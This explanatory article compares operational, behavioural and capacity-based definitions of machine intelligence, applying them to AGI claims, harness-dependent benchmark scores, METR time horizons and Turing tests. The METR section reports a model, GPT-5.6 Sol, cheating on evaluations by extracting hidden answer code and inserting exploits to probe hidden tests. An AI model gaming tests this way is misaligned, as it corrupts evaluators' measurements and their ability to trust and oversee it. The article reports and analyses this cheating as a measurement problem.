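# Operational, Behavioural and Capacity-Based Definitions of Intelligence in AI

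## Kinds of definition and the terms needed to compare them

Researchers who build or test artificial intelligence (AI) need a definition of machine intelligence, and they have proposed several. Some define it as passing a test. Others define it as a disposition to behave in certain ways, a capacity that behaviour reveals only in part, or the ability to do work that people now do for pay. The choice matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI system with broad, roughly human-level or higher ability. A system can count as generally intelligent under one definition but not another, even when everyone agrees on what it did.

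Much of the recent disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is about which standards to apply. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI was here, though according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) he offered no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such a declaration muddies the debate unless someone first defines the term, and that Astra still falls short of the conventional definitions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind one of the tests on which Astra did best, published the high scores but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Yet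 in February 2026, months before Astra's launch, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had argued in *Nature* that artificial systems were already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which examined how molecular manufacturing and automated arms production could destabilise relations between states. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation.

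The phrase did not spread from there. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, instead dates the coinage to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also conceded that no real system is totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined.

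The book described AGI in terms of self-understanding, autonomy, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. A machine could meet that description but fail Gubrud's if it were useless in a factory or an army, so the two early uses of the term were not equivalent. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) still found no broadly accepted precise definition a quarter of a century after Gubrud.

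### Definitions, indicators and tests

The computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that a definition influences the research that follows from it. He distinguishes two kinds of definition. A *dictionary definition* describes how people currently use a concept, which a survey could check. In a *working definition*, a researcher or team prescribes a use, usually to set a goal. The dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that definition to decide whether a submission is in scope, but it would lead a research project into chaos. A working definition may depart from ordinary usage on purpose, so pointing out that people don't use the word that way is not enough to refute it.

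Both sorts of definition are distinct from the methods for finding out whether they apply. A *construct*, in psychology, is an attribute that psychologists have to infer from what they observe because they cannot observe it directly. Reasoning ability is a construct, and on most views so is intelligence. An *indicator* is an observable result that someone takes as evidence of a construct but does not equate with it. Solving an unfamiliar logic problem is an indicator of reasoning ability, though a good reasoner may get it wrong on a bad day. A test is a procedure for obtaining such results under stated conditions, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

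The *Nature* comment treats test results as indicators. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, it relies on increasingly demanding levels of evidence rather than a single definitive test. The levels range from adequate conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, to revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and the comment places the leading language models on the first two. Using many results makes sense because any practical test has to use particular problems, and *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) points out that the choice of problems biases the result. A single test can therefore add evidence but can't settle whether a system is intelligent.

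A score also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools during a test or in use. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark, tests systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

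Intelligence can be attributed to the model alone or to the whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues favour evaluating the whole system because developers often do not disclose its inner workings, its parts may not be separable, and people use it with its tools attached. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent with a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

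### Carnap's four requirements

Working definitions are proposals, so some can be better than others, but nobody can show that one is true. Wang borrows his standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar muddle over "probability" in 1950. Carnap called the vague everyday concept the *explicandum* and its exact replacement the *explicatum*. He judged a replacement by whether it was more satisfactory than its rivals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) quotes his view that asking whether it is right or wrong "makes no good sense because there is no clear-cut answer". Carnap set four requirements for an explicatum.

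The first is similarity. The new concept should work in most cases where people used the old one, though considerable differences are permissible. In Carnap's example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, and science benefited. According to Wang, a definition that an average human fails does not define intelligence. Wang considers a definition too human-centred if its wording makes animal or machine intelligence impossible, and too broad if it admits a program for sorting lists, since most people do not think of sorting programs as intelligent.

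An exact definition needs clear rules of use. Wang takes this to rule out definitions that rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without defining those terms first. If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should also help people determine the degree. Joseph Chen notes a problem specific to comparing people with machines, where a word can be clear enough for each but mean different things. Engineers can add memory to a computer or find its memory full, but nobody can do either with a person, so a definition based on "memory" would compare two different properties.

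Carnap used "fruitfulness" to mean usefulness in stating general laws. Wang instead emphasises usefulness to the builder, for whom a fruitful definition sets a clear goal and helps decide which features of human intelligence a machine needs. A definition can be exact without being fruitful. Carnap recalled that some psychologists had defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it. Defining intelligence by a benchmark carries the same risk.

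Simplicity is the last requirement, and Carnap used it only to choose between concepts that met the others about equally well. The requirements can conflict. For example, Joseph Chen imagines defining intelligence as the speed of solving 1,000 equations, which is simple and exact but bears little resemblance to what anyone meant by the word. Wang accepts that researchers must compromise between the requirements and weight them subjectively, so two researchers who agree on all four may still choose different definitions.

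Carnap concluded that people had been using the word "probability" for two separate concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run relative frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. The same may be true of "intelligence". If so, Joseph Chen's hope for one universal definition is misplaced, and some of the quarrels over AGI are between people talking about different things.

### Having intelligence and having more of it

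Carnap also sorted concepts into classificatory ones, which put things into classes (intelligent or not), comparative ones, which order them (more intelligent than), and quantitative ones, which assign them numbers (an IQ of 110). "AGI has arrived" is a classificatory claim, so it needs a threshold, which an ordering does not supply. Even if Astra outscores every earlier model, that does not settle whether Astra or any of the others is generally intelligent.

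An ordering also does not provide a scale. Wang observes that things can be comparable without being measurable, either because the ordering is partial, leaving some pairs unranked, or because there is no natural unit. If one system remembers better and another reasons better, neither is more intelligent unless someone decides how to weigh memory against reasoning.

IQ is an example of how easily people confuse these questions. An IQ score gives a person's position among other human test-takers, so, as Joseph Chen notes, a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large advance for an AI system but look trivial on the human scale. Being able to take the test is not a threshold for intelligence either, because a person who cannot communicate with the examiner may be more intelligent than someone who takes the test and does badly.

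### Three logical forms

Suppose a program computes sums correctly, but a fault in its output channel keeps the answers from reaching the examiner. It scores zero on an arithmetic test. Can it do arithmetic?

An *operational definition* equates a concept with the outcome of a stated procedure. If arithmetical ability is defined as passing a particular test, a program that fails the test has no arithmetical ability, even if a fault caused the failure. Under this definition, there is no separate ability that the score could misrepresent. The psychologist Edwin Boring's statement that intelligence is what intelligence tests test is a definition of this kind.

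A *behavioural definition* equates intelligence with a disposition to give certain outputs in response to certain inputs, whatever happens inside the system. The disposition covers questions nobody has asked as well as those on the test. Whether the faulty program meets such a definition depends on whether the channel counts as part of the system. If it does, the system is not disposed to answer any sum. If the channel instead belongs to the surroundings, the program gives the right output every time, but the examiner doesn't receive it.

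A *capacity definition* equates intelligence with what a system can do under suitable conditions, even if it does not do it. A working channel is a suitable condition, so the program had the capacity to do arithmetic even when its channel was not working.

Now repair the channel and replace the program with one that merely stores the answers to those twenty questions. It passes, so under the operational definition it has the ability. Under the behavioural one it lacks it, since a twenty-first sum would find it out. (A table big enough to hold a reply to everything an examiner could ask would satisfy the behavioural definition as well, which is roughly the philosopher Ned Block's objection to it.)

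Under a capacity definition, nearly everything qualifies unless someone states which conditions are suitable. A computer with no arithmetic program, for example, could add if an engineer installed one. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, raise the same problem. If intelligence is defined as a given score under a given procedure, the scores are results of two different procedures and don't conflict. A capacity definition requires deciding whether preserving the model's reasoning between requests is more like removing an obstacle to an ability it already has or more like giving it a tool that supplies the ability.

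### Form and task domain

The *task domain* of a definition is the set of tasks or situations in which it requires success. Examples are paid work, conversation, novel puzzles and the range of human cognitive abilities. An *economic definition* identifies intelligence by paid work, labour substitution or profit. "Economic" describes which tasks count, so it specifies a task domain rather than a fourth form of definition.

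The well-known economic definitions of AGI take different forms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) relays reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognise AGI only once OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. If the profits must already have been earned, the definition is operational, but the words "can generate" suggest capacity. OpenAI's Charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, splits into breadth across kinds of work and independence from human direction. The Charter's phrase does not make clear whether a system must already outperform people or only be able to do so if firms used it. The "employment test" that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed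 in 2005 requires, despite its name, that programs be *able* to perform the jobs people ordinarily do.

Crossing form with domain gives twelve combinations. The wording in the grid is schematic.

| | Conversation | Novel puzzles | Human cognitive abilities | Paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operational** | Passed a stated conversation test | Reached a set score on a fixed puzzle benchmark | Reached a set score on an IQ test | Earned a stated sum in profit |
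| **Behavioural** | Would reply sensibly to whatever anyone says | Would give a correct solution to any puzzle of the kind | Would respond as well as a person on any cognitive task | Would turn out acceptable work in response to any job's instructions |
| **Capacity** | Could converse, given a working channel and a shared language | Could work out unfamiliar rules, given time and memory | Could reason, learn, plan and so on at human level under fair conditions | Could do most jobs if employers deployed it |

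Disagreements along a row are about which tasks matter, and disagreements down a column are about what it takes to succeed at them. Marcus's complaint about Astra involves both. He argues that good results on particular benchmarks do not show that a system can cope generally, objecting both to the narrowness of the tasks and to inferring an ability from a score.

### Wang's five ways of likening a machine to a mind

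Wang instead sorts working definitions by the way in which a machine has to resemble a human. He describes an agent over a period of time by its sequences of percepts, P = ⟨p_0, …, p_t⟩, internal states, S = ⟨s_0, …, s_t⟩, and actions, A = ⟨a_0, …, a_t⟩. A human is H = ⟨P_H, S_H, A_H⟩ and a computer is C = ⟨P_C, S_C, A_C⟩. A working definition of machine intelligence specifies what it means for C to be similar to H, written C ≈ H. In the table, p_C(i) is the computer's percept at moment i, and the other lowercase letters follow the same pattern.

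| Perspective | What has to match | Nearest logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | None of the three |
| Behaviour | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Behavioural |
| Capability | p_C(i) ≈ p_H(j) and a_C(i) ≈ a_H(j), for some moments i and j | Capacity, or operational once someone fixes the problems and the pass mark |
| Function | f_C ≈ f_H, where a_C(i) = f_C(p_C(i)) and a_H(j) = f_H(p_H(j)) | Behavioural or capacity |
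| Principle | F_C ≈ F_H, where A_C = F_C(P_C) and A_H = F_H(P_H) | Capacity |

Structure is the only perspective that requires a system's internal states to match those of the human brain, as in brain simulation projects. It fits none of the three logical forms because they all leave open how a system works inside. Wang thinks it is too human-centred, and compares it to trying to fly like a bird, which is a different engineering goal from flying.

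A definition that drops S is behavioural, and the Turing test is the best-known example. The test uses human conduct as its standard, but a behavioural definition doesn't have to. A disposition to give correct sums is also behavioural, and it is not especially human. Wang objects to the human standard because an intelligent extraterrestrial could hardly pass for human.

Capability requires machine and human to match only at certain moments, when they give similar solutions to similar problems. Wang's "capability" is therefore not quite capacity in the sense above. People state it as an ability ("the ability to solve hard problems", in Marvin Minsky's phrase), but the formula refers to solutions actually given, and with a fixed list of problems it becomes an operational definition. The list is hard to choose because, if intelligence is defined as solving problems that only human minds can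 solve, each problem drops off the list as soon as a machine solves it.

Function definitions compare systems by the mapping f from inputs to answers, rather than by particular answers. AI textbooks take this approach, with chapters on reasoning, learning and planning. The mapping also covers inputs the system has never received, so a function definition is behavioural if it concerns only the mapping, and capacity-based if it attributes to the system a faculty it may not use. Wang worries about fragmentation, because researchers specify each function separately and the results do not combine easily.

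A definition by principle covers a system's whole history instead of single problems. F maps everything the system has experienced to everything it does, so it includes how the system changes as it learns. Wang's own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is of this kind. Many researchers doubt that anything as untidy as intelligence has such a principle, and Wang accepts that they will keep doubting it until someone builds a system based on one and others recognise that system as intelligent.

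The choice of perspective can decide questions that look factual, such as whether machines could become more intelligent than people. Wang reasons that if intelligence is a set of solvable problems, this is possible and perhaps inevitable, since the set machines can solve keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles that humans and machines share, a machine may be far more powerful at particular problems, but there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to reach.

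Wang denies that the five perspectives are partial views that researchers could eventually combine. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. Even an accurate simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, because behaviour also depends on the body and on experience. In practice, however, Wang finds that adherents of every perspective, except perhaps structure, evaluate systems by giving them tasks. Researchers can therefore cite the same score as evidence in arguments about quite different properties.

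## Operational definitions: intelligence as the result of a test

An operational definition would end such arguments by defining intelligence as nothing more than the result of a test. The idea comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to devise new gauges and ask how he could know what pressure he had reached. *Operationalism* (2009), Hasok Chang's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as unsurprising that Bridgman, in this position, came to worry about concepts that nobody could measure.

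Physicists treated simultaneity as a property of two events until Einstein asked how an observer could establish that distant events happened at the same time. He found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded from this that physicists should define concepts by operations instead of by properties, writing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, the length of a house lot is the number of times a surveyor can lay a rod along it. Newton's absolute time, which supposedly flows without regard to anything external, is meaningless because no operation measures it.

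Edwin Boring had already made a similar claim about intelligence in 1923, when he wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition, to be used only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. The article is less operational than this slogan, because its fuller wording is "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test" and it describes intelligence as a common factor in many abilities, something like the power of an engine.

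Few people have held this view literally. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when taken out of context, and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner denied in *Cumulative Record* that anyone could take it literally. The literal view is still worth examining because it is easy to adopt without noticing when a benchmark score seems to establish what a system is. Below, "strict operationalist" means someone who holds the literal view.

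### What the definition is good for

Boring put his definition to its best use when he warned against reading too much into a test result. Army psychologists had found that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed people who took it to mean that the average adult had the mind of a fourteen-year-old. Boring answered that the figure described only performance on the tests. Skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life, and the army had competent surgeons who scored badly.

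The same restraint would help with AI. Anyone with access to the model and the test can check the claim that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. The claim doesn't assume a hidden faculty of reasoning, so people who disagree about whether language models think can still agree about the score. Contracts need criteria that can be checked in this way, which is one attraction of defining AGI as reaching a set amount of profit. Lavoisier set a respectable precedent in chemistry when he counted a substance as an element if nobody had yet decomposed it. Chemists could apply that rule without a theory of what matter is made of.

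Psychologists liked operations because they were public. S. S. Stevens, Boring's student, wanted to replace talk of experience with talk of reactions, which a laboratory can measure and record. Bridgman, however, thought an operation was private to whoever performed it, and he saw no justification for simply trusting someone else's report.

### A test that cannot be wrong

Block objects in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that an operational definition makes the measuring instrument infallible. He was discussing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, but his objection applies to any test. If being intelligent is nothing more than passing the test, it is absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason, such as the faulty output channel in the earlier example.

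A program that answers ten true-or-false questions at random will get all of them right about once in a thousand attempts. If full marks define knowledge of the subject, the program knows the subject only on that attempt.

An operationalist can respond by changing the procedure, for instance by requiring full marks on five separate tests, which would catch nearly every guesser. But a strict operationalist cannot justify the longer procedure by saying that a single pass may be luck and so misrepresent what the program knows, because on that view there is no knowledge behind the result to misrepresent. Boring offers a better justification. He studied intelligence by correlating test scores with other performances, and a longer test may correlate better with them. Choosing a test for its usefulness is respectable, but it implies that the short test's classification of the guesser was unhelpful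 rather than wrong, whereas most people would say that the guesser never knew the subject.

Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, illustrate how hard it is to accept the definition when the results are unwelcome. They quote Boring and mention that ChatGPT scored 155 on the verbal part of an IQ test in spring 2023, but they doubt that we should conclude from this that ChatGPT is intelligent. A strict operationalist could object that ChatGPT had skipped the spatial puzzles, but would have to accept the result if ChatGPT had taken the whole test.

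Chang, drawing on the philosopher Donald Gillies, argues more generally that a method that defines a concept is automatically valid as a measure of it, so there is no point in asking whether it measures the right thing. That question, which psychologists call construct validity, makes sense only if the concept means more than the method.

### One concept for each procedure

Bridgman accepted that if operations define a concept, different operations define different concepts, a consequence that many of his readers found intolerable. A surveyor measures a field with a rod. Astronomers can't measure the distance to the moon that way, so they time a beam of light there and back. Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, these two kinds of length should have separate names. He allowed scientists to use one name for both for convenience, provided that the methods gave the same numbers wherever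 both could be used.

Anyone who defines a concept by a procedure has to decide how finely to distinguish procedures. Bridgman worried about the temperature of the measuring rod, its acceleration between one position and the next, and whether someone measuring a moving street car should jump on from the front or from behind. He wanted experiments to decide which details made a difference. AI evaluations also have many such details. Astra's two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 would define two concepts, and a change in the wording of a prompt might define a third.

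The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that defining a separate concept for each procedure would leave science with an endless and unmanageable number of concepts. He thought that science aims at a simple, unified account, and that scientists often have to revise their original procedures as they discover laws connecting one quantity with another. A strict operationalist cannot describe such a revision as an improvement. On this view, researchers who correct wrong answers in a benchmark's key have replaced one concept with another, and they cannot say that the old scores were mistaken.

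Bridgman had a partial defence. Two procedures may measure the same feature of the world, but someone has to show that they do, and a shared name makes it tempting to assume so. Hempel's complaint is strongest in physics, where well-tested laws connect different measurements. Bridgman's caution suits AI evaluation better, because two benchmarks may both be labelled "reasoning" before anyone has established that a system's score on one predicts its score on the other. That caution is a reason to look for evidence of such a relationship, but it doesn't rule one out.

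### Operationalising a concept without defining it away

Both objections assume that the operation gives the whole meaning of the concept. Uljana Feest, a philosopher of science, argues that most of the early operationists in psychology did not assume this. As Chang quotes her, they were "partially and temporarily" specifying how they used a term by naming the indicators they would rely on. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured hunger by the time since the last feeding but never denied that hunger was a feeling.

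Feest's main example in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, an interview with Jon Sutton (2025), is memory. Under certain conditions people do badly on ordinary recall and recognition tests but well on priming tests, which detect the influence of an earlier experience without asking anyone to remember it. Psychologists inferred a separate kind of memory, now called implicit memory. At first they had little else besides the priming tests to go on, so they used the tests to specify what they were studying. That gave them something to investigate, and the investigation could lead to other ways of measuring it. This would not have been possible if implicit memory had meant only a result on a priming test.

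Textbooks conflate operationalising a concept with defining it. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) recounts the example taught to psychology undergraduates, in which a researcher who cannot measure anger directly measures loudness of voice or blood pressure instead and calls that the operational definition. But a researcher who uses blood pressure as a sign of anger has only *operationalised* anger, and can still discover that blood pressure also rises when people climb stairs. If the researcher had *defined* anger as raised blood pressure, they would have to conclude that climbing stairs makes people angry.

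Operationalising treats a test score as a sign of intelligence, which avoids Block's objection because a sign can mislead. It also lets researchers use several procedures to study one concept. But it gives up the guarantee that made the strict view attractive, so researchers have to show that the score indicates what they say it does. That seems a fair exchange, since the guarantee held only because the strict definition made it impossible for the test to be wrong.

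### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert four hours. Ballerano (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* that these are hours of human work, not the model's running time. Ballerano adds that the figure describes the test set as a whole, so the model may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others.

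To obtain it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It runs the model on the same tasks, scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for probabilities. If t is the time a task takes a skilled person, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

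Here h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h the exponent is zero, so p = 1/2. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen.

A hypothetical model makes twenty attempts at one-hour tasks and twenty at sixteen-hour tasks. It succeeds 16 times on the short tasks and 4 times on the long ones, giving odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. With only two lengths, the curve passes exactly through both results. The logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount with each doubling of task length. Sixteen hours is four doublings of one hour, so the odds are even after two doublings, at 4 hours. (β is ln 16 / 4, or about 0.69.) The model never attempted a four-hour task, so its horizon is an estimate from the fitted curve, and a few results on long tasks can change it substantially.

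Suppose that on six of its sixteen failed attempts at the long tasks, the model had produced the required result by cheating. If we count those attempts as successes, it succeeds on 10 of 20 attempts and its horizon is 16 hours. If we exclude them, it succeeds on 4 of 14 and its horizon is about 5.3 hours. If there had been eight such attempts and we counted them all as successes, it would have succeeded on 12 of 20, and the curve would not fall to 50% until about 50 hours, three times the length of the longest task.

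### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

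| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots, which would make you doubt the scale.

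A strict operationalist would have no reason to question it. On this view, METR's three scoring procedures define three different concepts, so their results don't contradict one another. If a single horizon is needed, it is 11.3 hours, because METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure. A strict operationalist would also see no further question about whether Sol could "really" manage longer tasks.

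This position is hard to reconcile with reporting a confidence interval, which is a range for an unknown quantity. If the horizon simply is what the procedure produced, nothing about it is unknown. The operationalist could say that the interval concerns what would happen if METR repeated the procedure with other tasks of the same kind. But nobody has performed those repetitions, so the definition now covers how Sol would behave as well as how it did behave, which makes it a behavioural definition.

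The scoring rule is also a problem, because to call an attempt cheating, METR has to distinguish solving a task from obtaining the score for it. An operationalist can write that distinction into the procedure, but then the result depends on how well METR detects cheating and on what it judges a task to permit, so scoring is less mechanical than the formula suggests. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with access that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

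Someone who believes in an underlying ability would treat the three values as estimates of one quantity, and at most one of them can be right. Counting cheating as failure may give too low a value, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success probably gives too high a value, since finding an answer in hidden source code is no evidence that the model could produce it. Discarding the attempts avoids bias only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve, discarding those attempts removes failures and inflates the horizon.

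METR itself reasons this way. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. An operationalist could use the same evidence to predict Sol's results on future tests, but not to decide which of the three horizons was closest to the truth.

The believer still has to say which ability they mean. Finding an exploit in a test environment takes skill with software, and a company hiring someone to find security flaws might reasonably count it. But if the ability is writing the requested program by permitted means, exploits are little evidence of it. "Ability at long software tasks" is too vague to settle how to score exploits, so the operationalist is right to demand a stated procedure here.

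### Longer tasks and real work

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand. Faisal also reports that the models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

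METR's new test suite includes much longer tasks because the older suite stopped giving reliable values above sixteen hours, as the strongest models had begun to succeed at nearly everything in it. Bridgman had the same problem with his pressure gauges. By his principles, a horizon from the new suite and one from the old are different concepts, and they may share a name only if they agree for models measured reliably by both suites.

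Chang gives an example of what happens when the link between two scales is weak. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by the shrinkage of clay, because a glass thermometer would have melted. He assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to temperature. He later converted his scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at low temperatures and with clay at high ones. The conversion gave 21,877°F for his air-furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell showed that Wedgwood's figures made no sense. Chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, but on Wedgwood's scale its melting point was more than four times as high as red heat.

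Daniell's argument relied on what people already knew about fires, fuel and metals, not on a better thermometer. A strict operationalist would have had to dismiss this knowledge as irrelevant to a scale defined by clay. Chang concludes that operationalism is more useful as a warning against extending a concept to new cases without concrete procedures to support it.

The warning also applies to extending METR's horizon from test tasks to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a computer can mark right or wrong tend to be tidier than real work. Naam also argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. A strict operationalist could reply that these data measure something else, so they cannot conflict with METR's. But many people cite METR's chart because they want to know how soon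 AI will do real research, and for that purpose they need evidence that the two measurements correlate.

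## Behavioural definitions: the Turing test and the lookup-table objection

The British mathematician Alan Turing also wanted to replace a vague question with a procedure. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the interrogator tries to tell which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version now called the Turing test, the machine pretends to be a person and the interrogator compares it with a real one.

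Turing offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", but a replacement needs some connection with the original. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing test as interactive proof*, notes that nobody would accept "Can machines calculate square roots to any precision?" as a substitute. Turing conceded that he could not abandon the original question altogether, because people would disagree about whether his substitute was appropriate.

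Turing treated passing the test as, at most, a sufficient condition for thinking. A man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, yet he can think. Similarly, a machine might think differently from a man and so fail to pass for one. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but said that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game satisfactorily. A definition would also have to give a necessary condition, which Turing did not claim to do.

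Turing's criterion has no fixed pass mark, since it depends on how often the man fools the interrogator in the original game. *Who are you?* (2026) traces the pass mark sometimes attributed to him, fooling 30% of judges after five minutes, to a separate prediction. Turing expected that by around the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

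### Judges who are too strict or too easily fooled

Block avoids making the test infallible by defining intelligence as a *disposition* to pass it, so a lucky pass or an accidental failure no longer decides whether a system is intelligent. But the definition still depends on what would satisfy a human judge, and Block thinks judges can err in two ways.

Judges may be prejudiced against unusual minds. An intelligent machine might fail only because a sharp judge recognised its "machinish" style. Turing's rules could be changed so that the judge decides whether each respondent is as intelligent as an average person, instead of which one is the machine. But the definition would then be circular, because it would define intelligence by judgements of intelligence. A judge who dislikes the machine's style of thought may also still mark it down.

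Judges may also be gullible. Block's example is ELIZA, a program published by Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966 that imitates a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It searches each remark for ranked keywords. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so it answers "My father is afraid of everybody" by asking what else comes to mind when you think of your father. It turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", so it can repeat a complaint back as a question. If it finds no keyword, it can return to an earlier sentence containing "my" or give a stock reply. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore what it can do, but a program with more elaborate tricks might. Block thinks it would be silly to let the gullibility of interrogators decide whether a machine thinks.

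### The three-party test of Jones and Bergen

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) measured how often people make such mistakes. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays participants for research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. Participants took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned, and played 1,023 games in all.

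Each language model received one of two prompts. The basic prompt stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers also included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were paying attention, since people choosing at random would pick it as the human half the time.

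Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the AI system as the human.

| AI system and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
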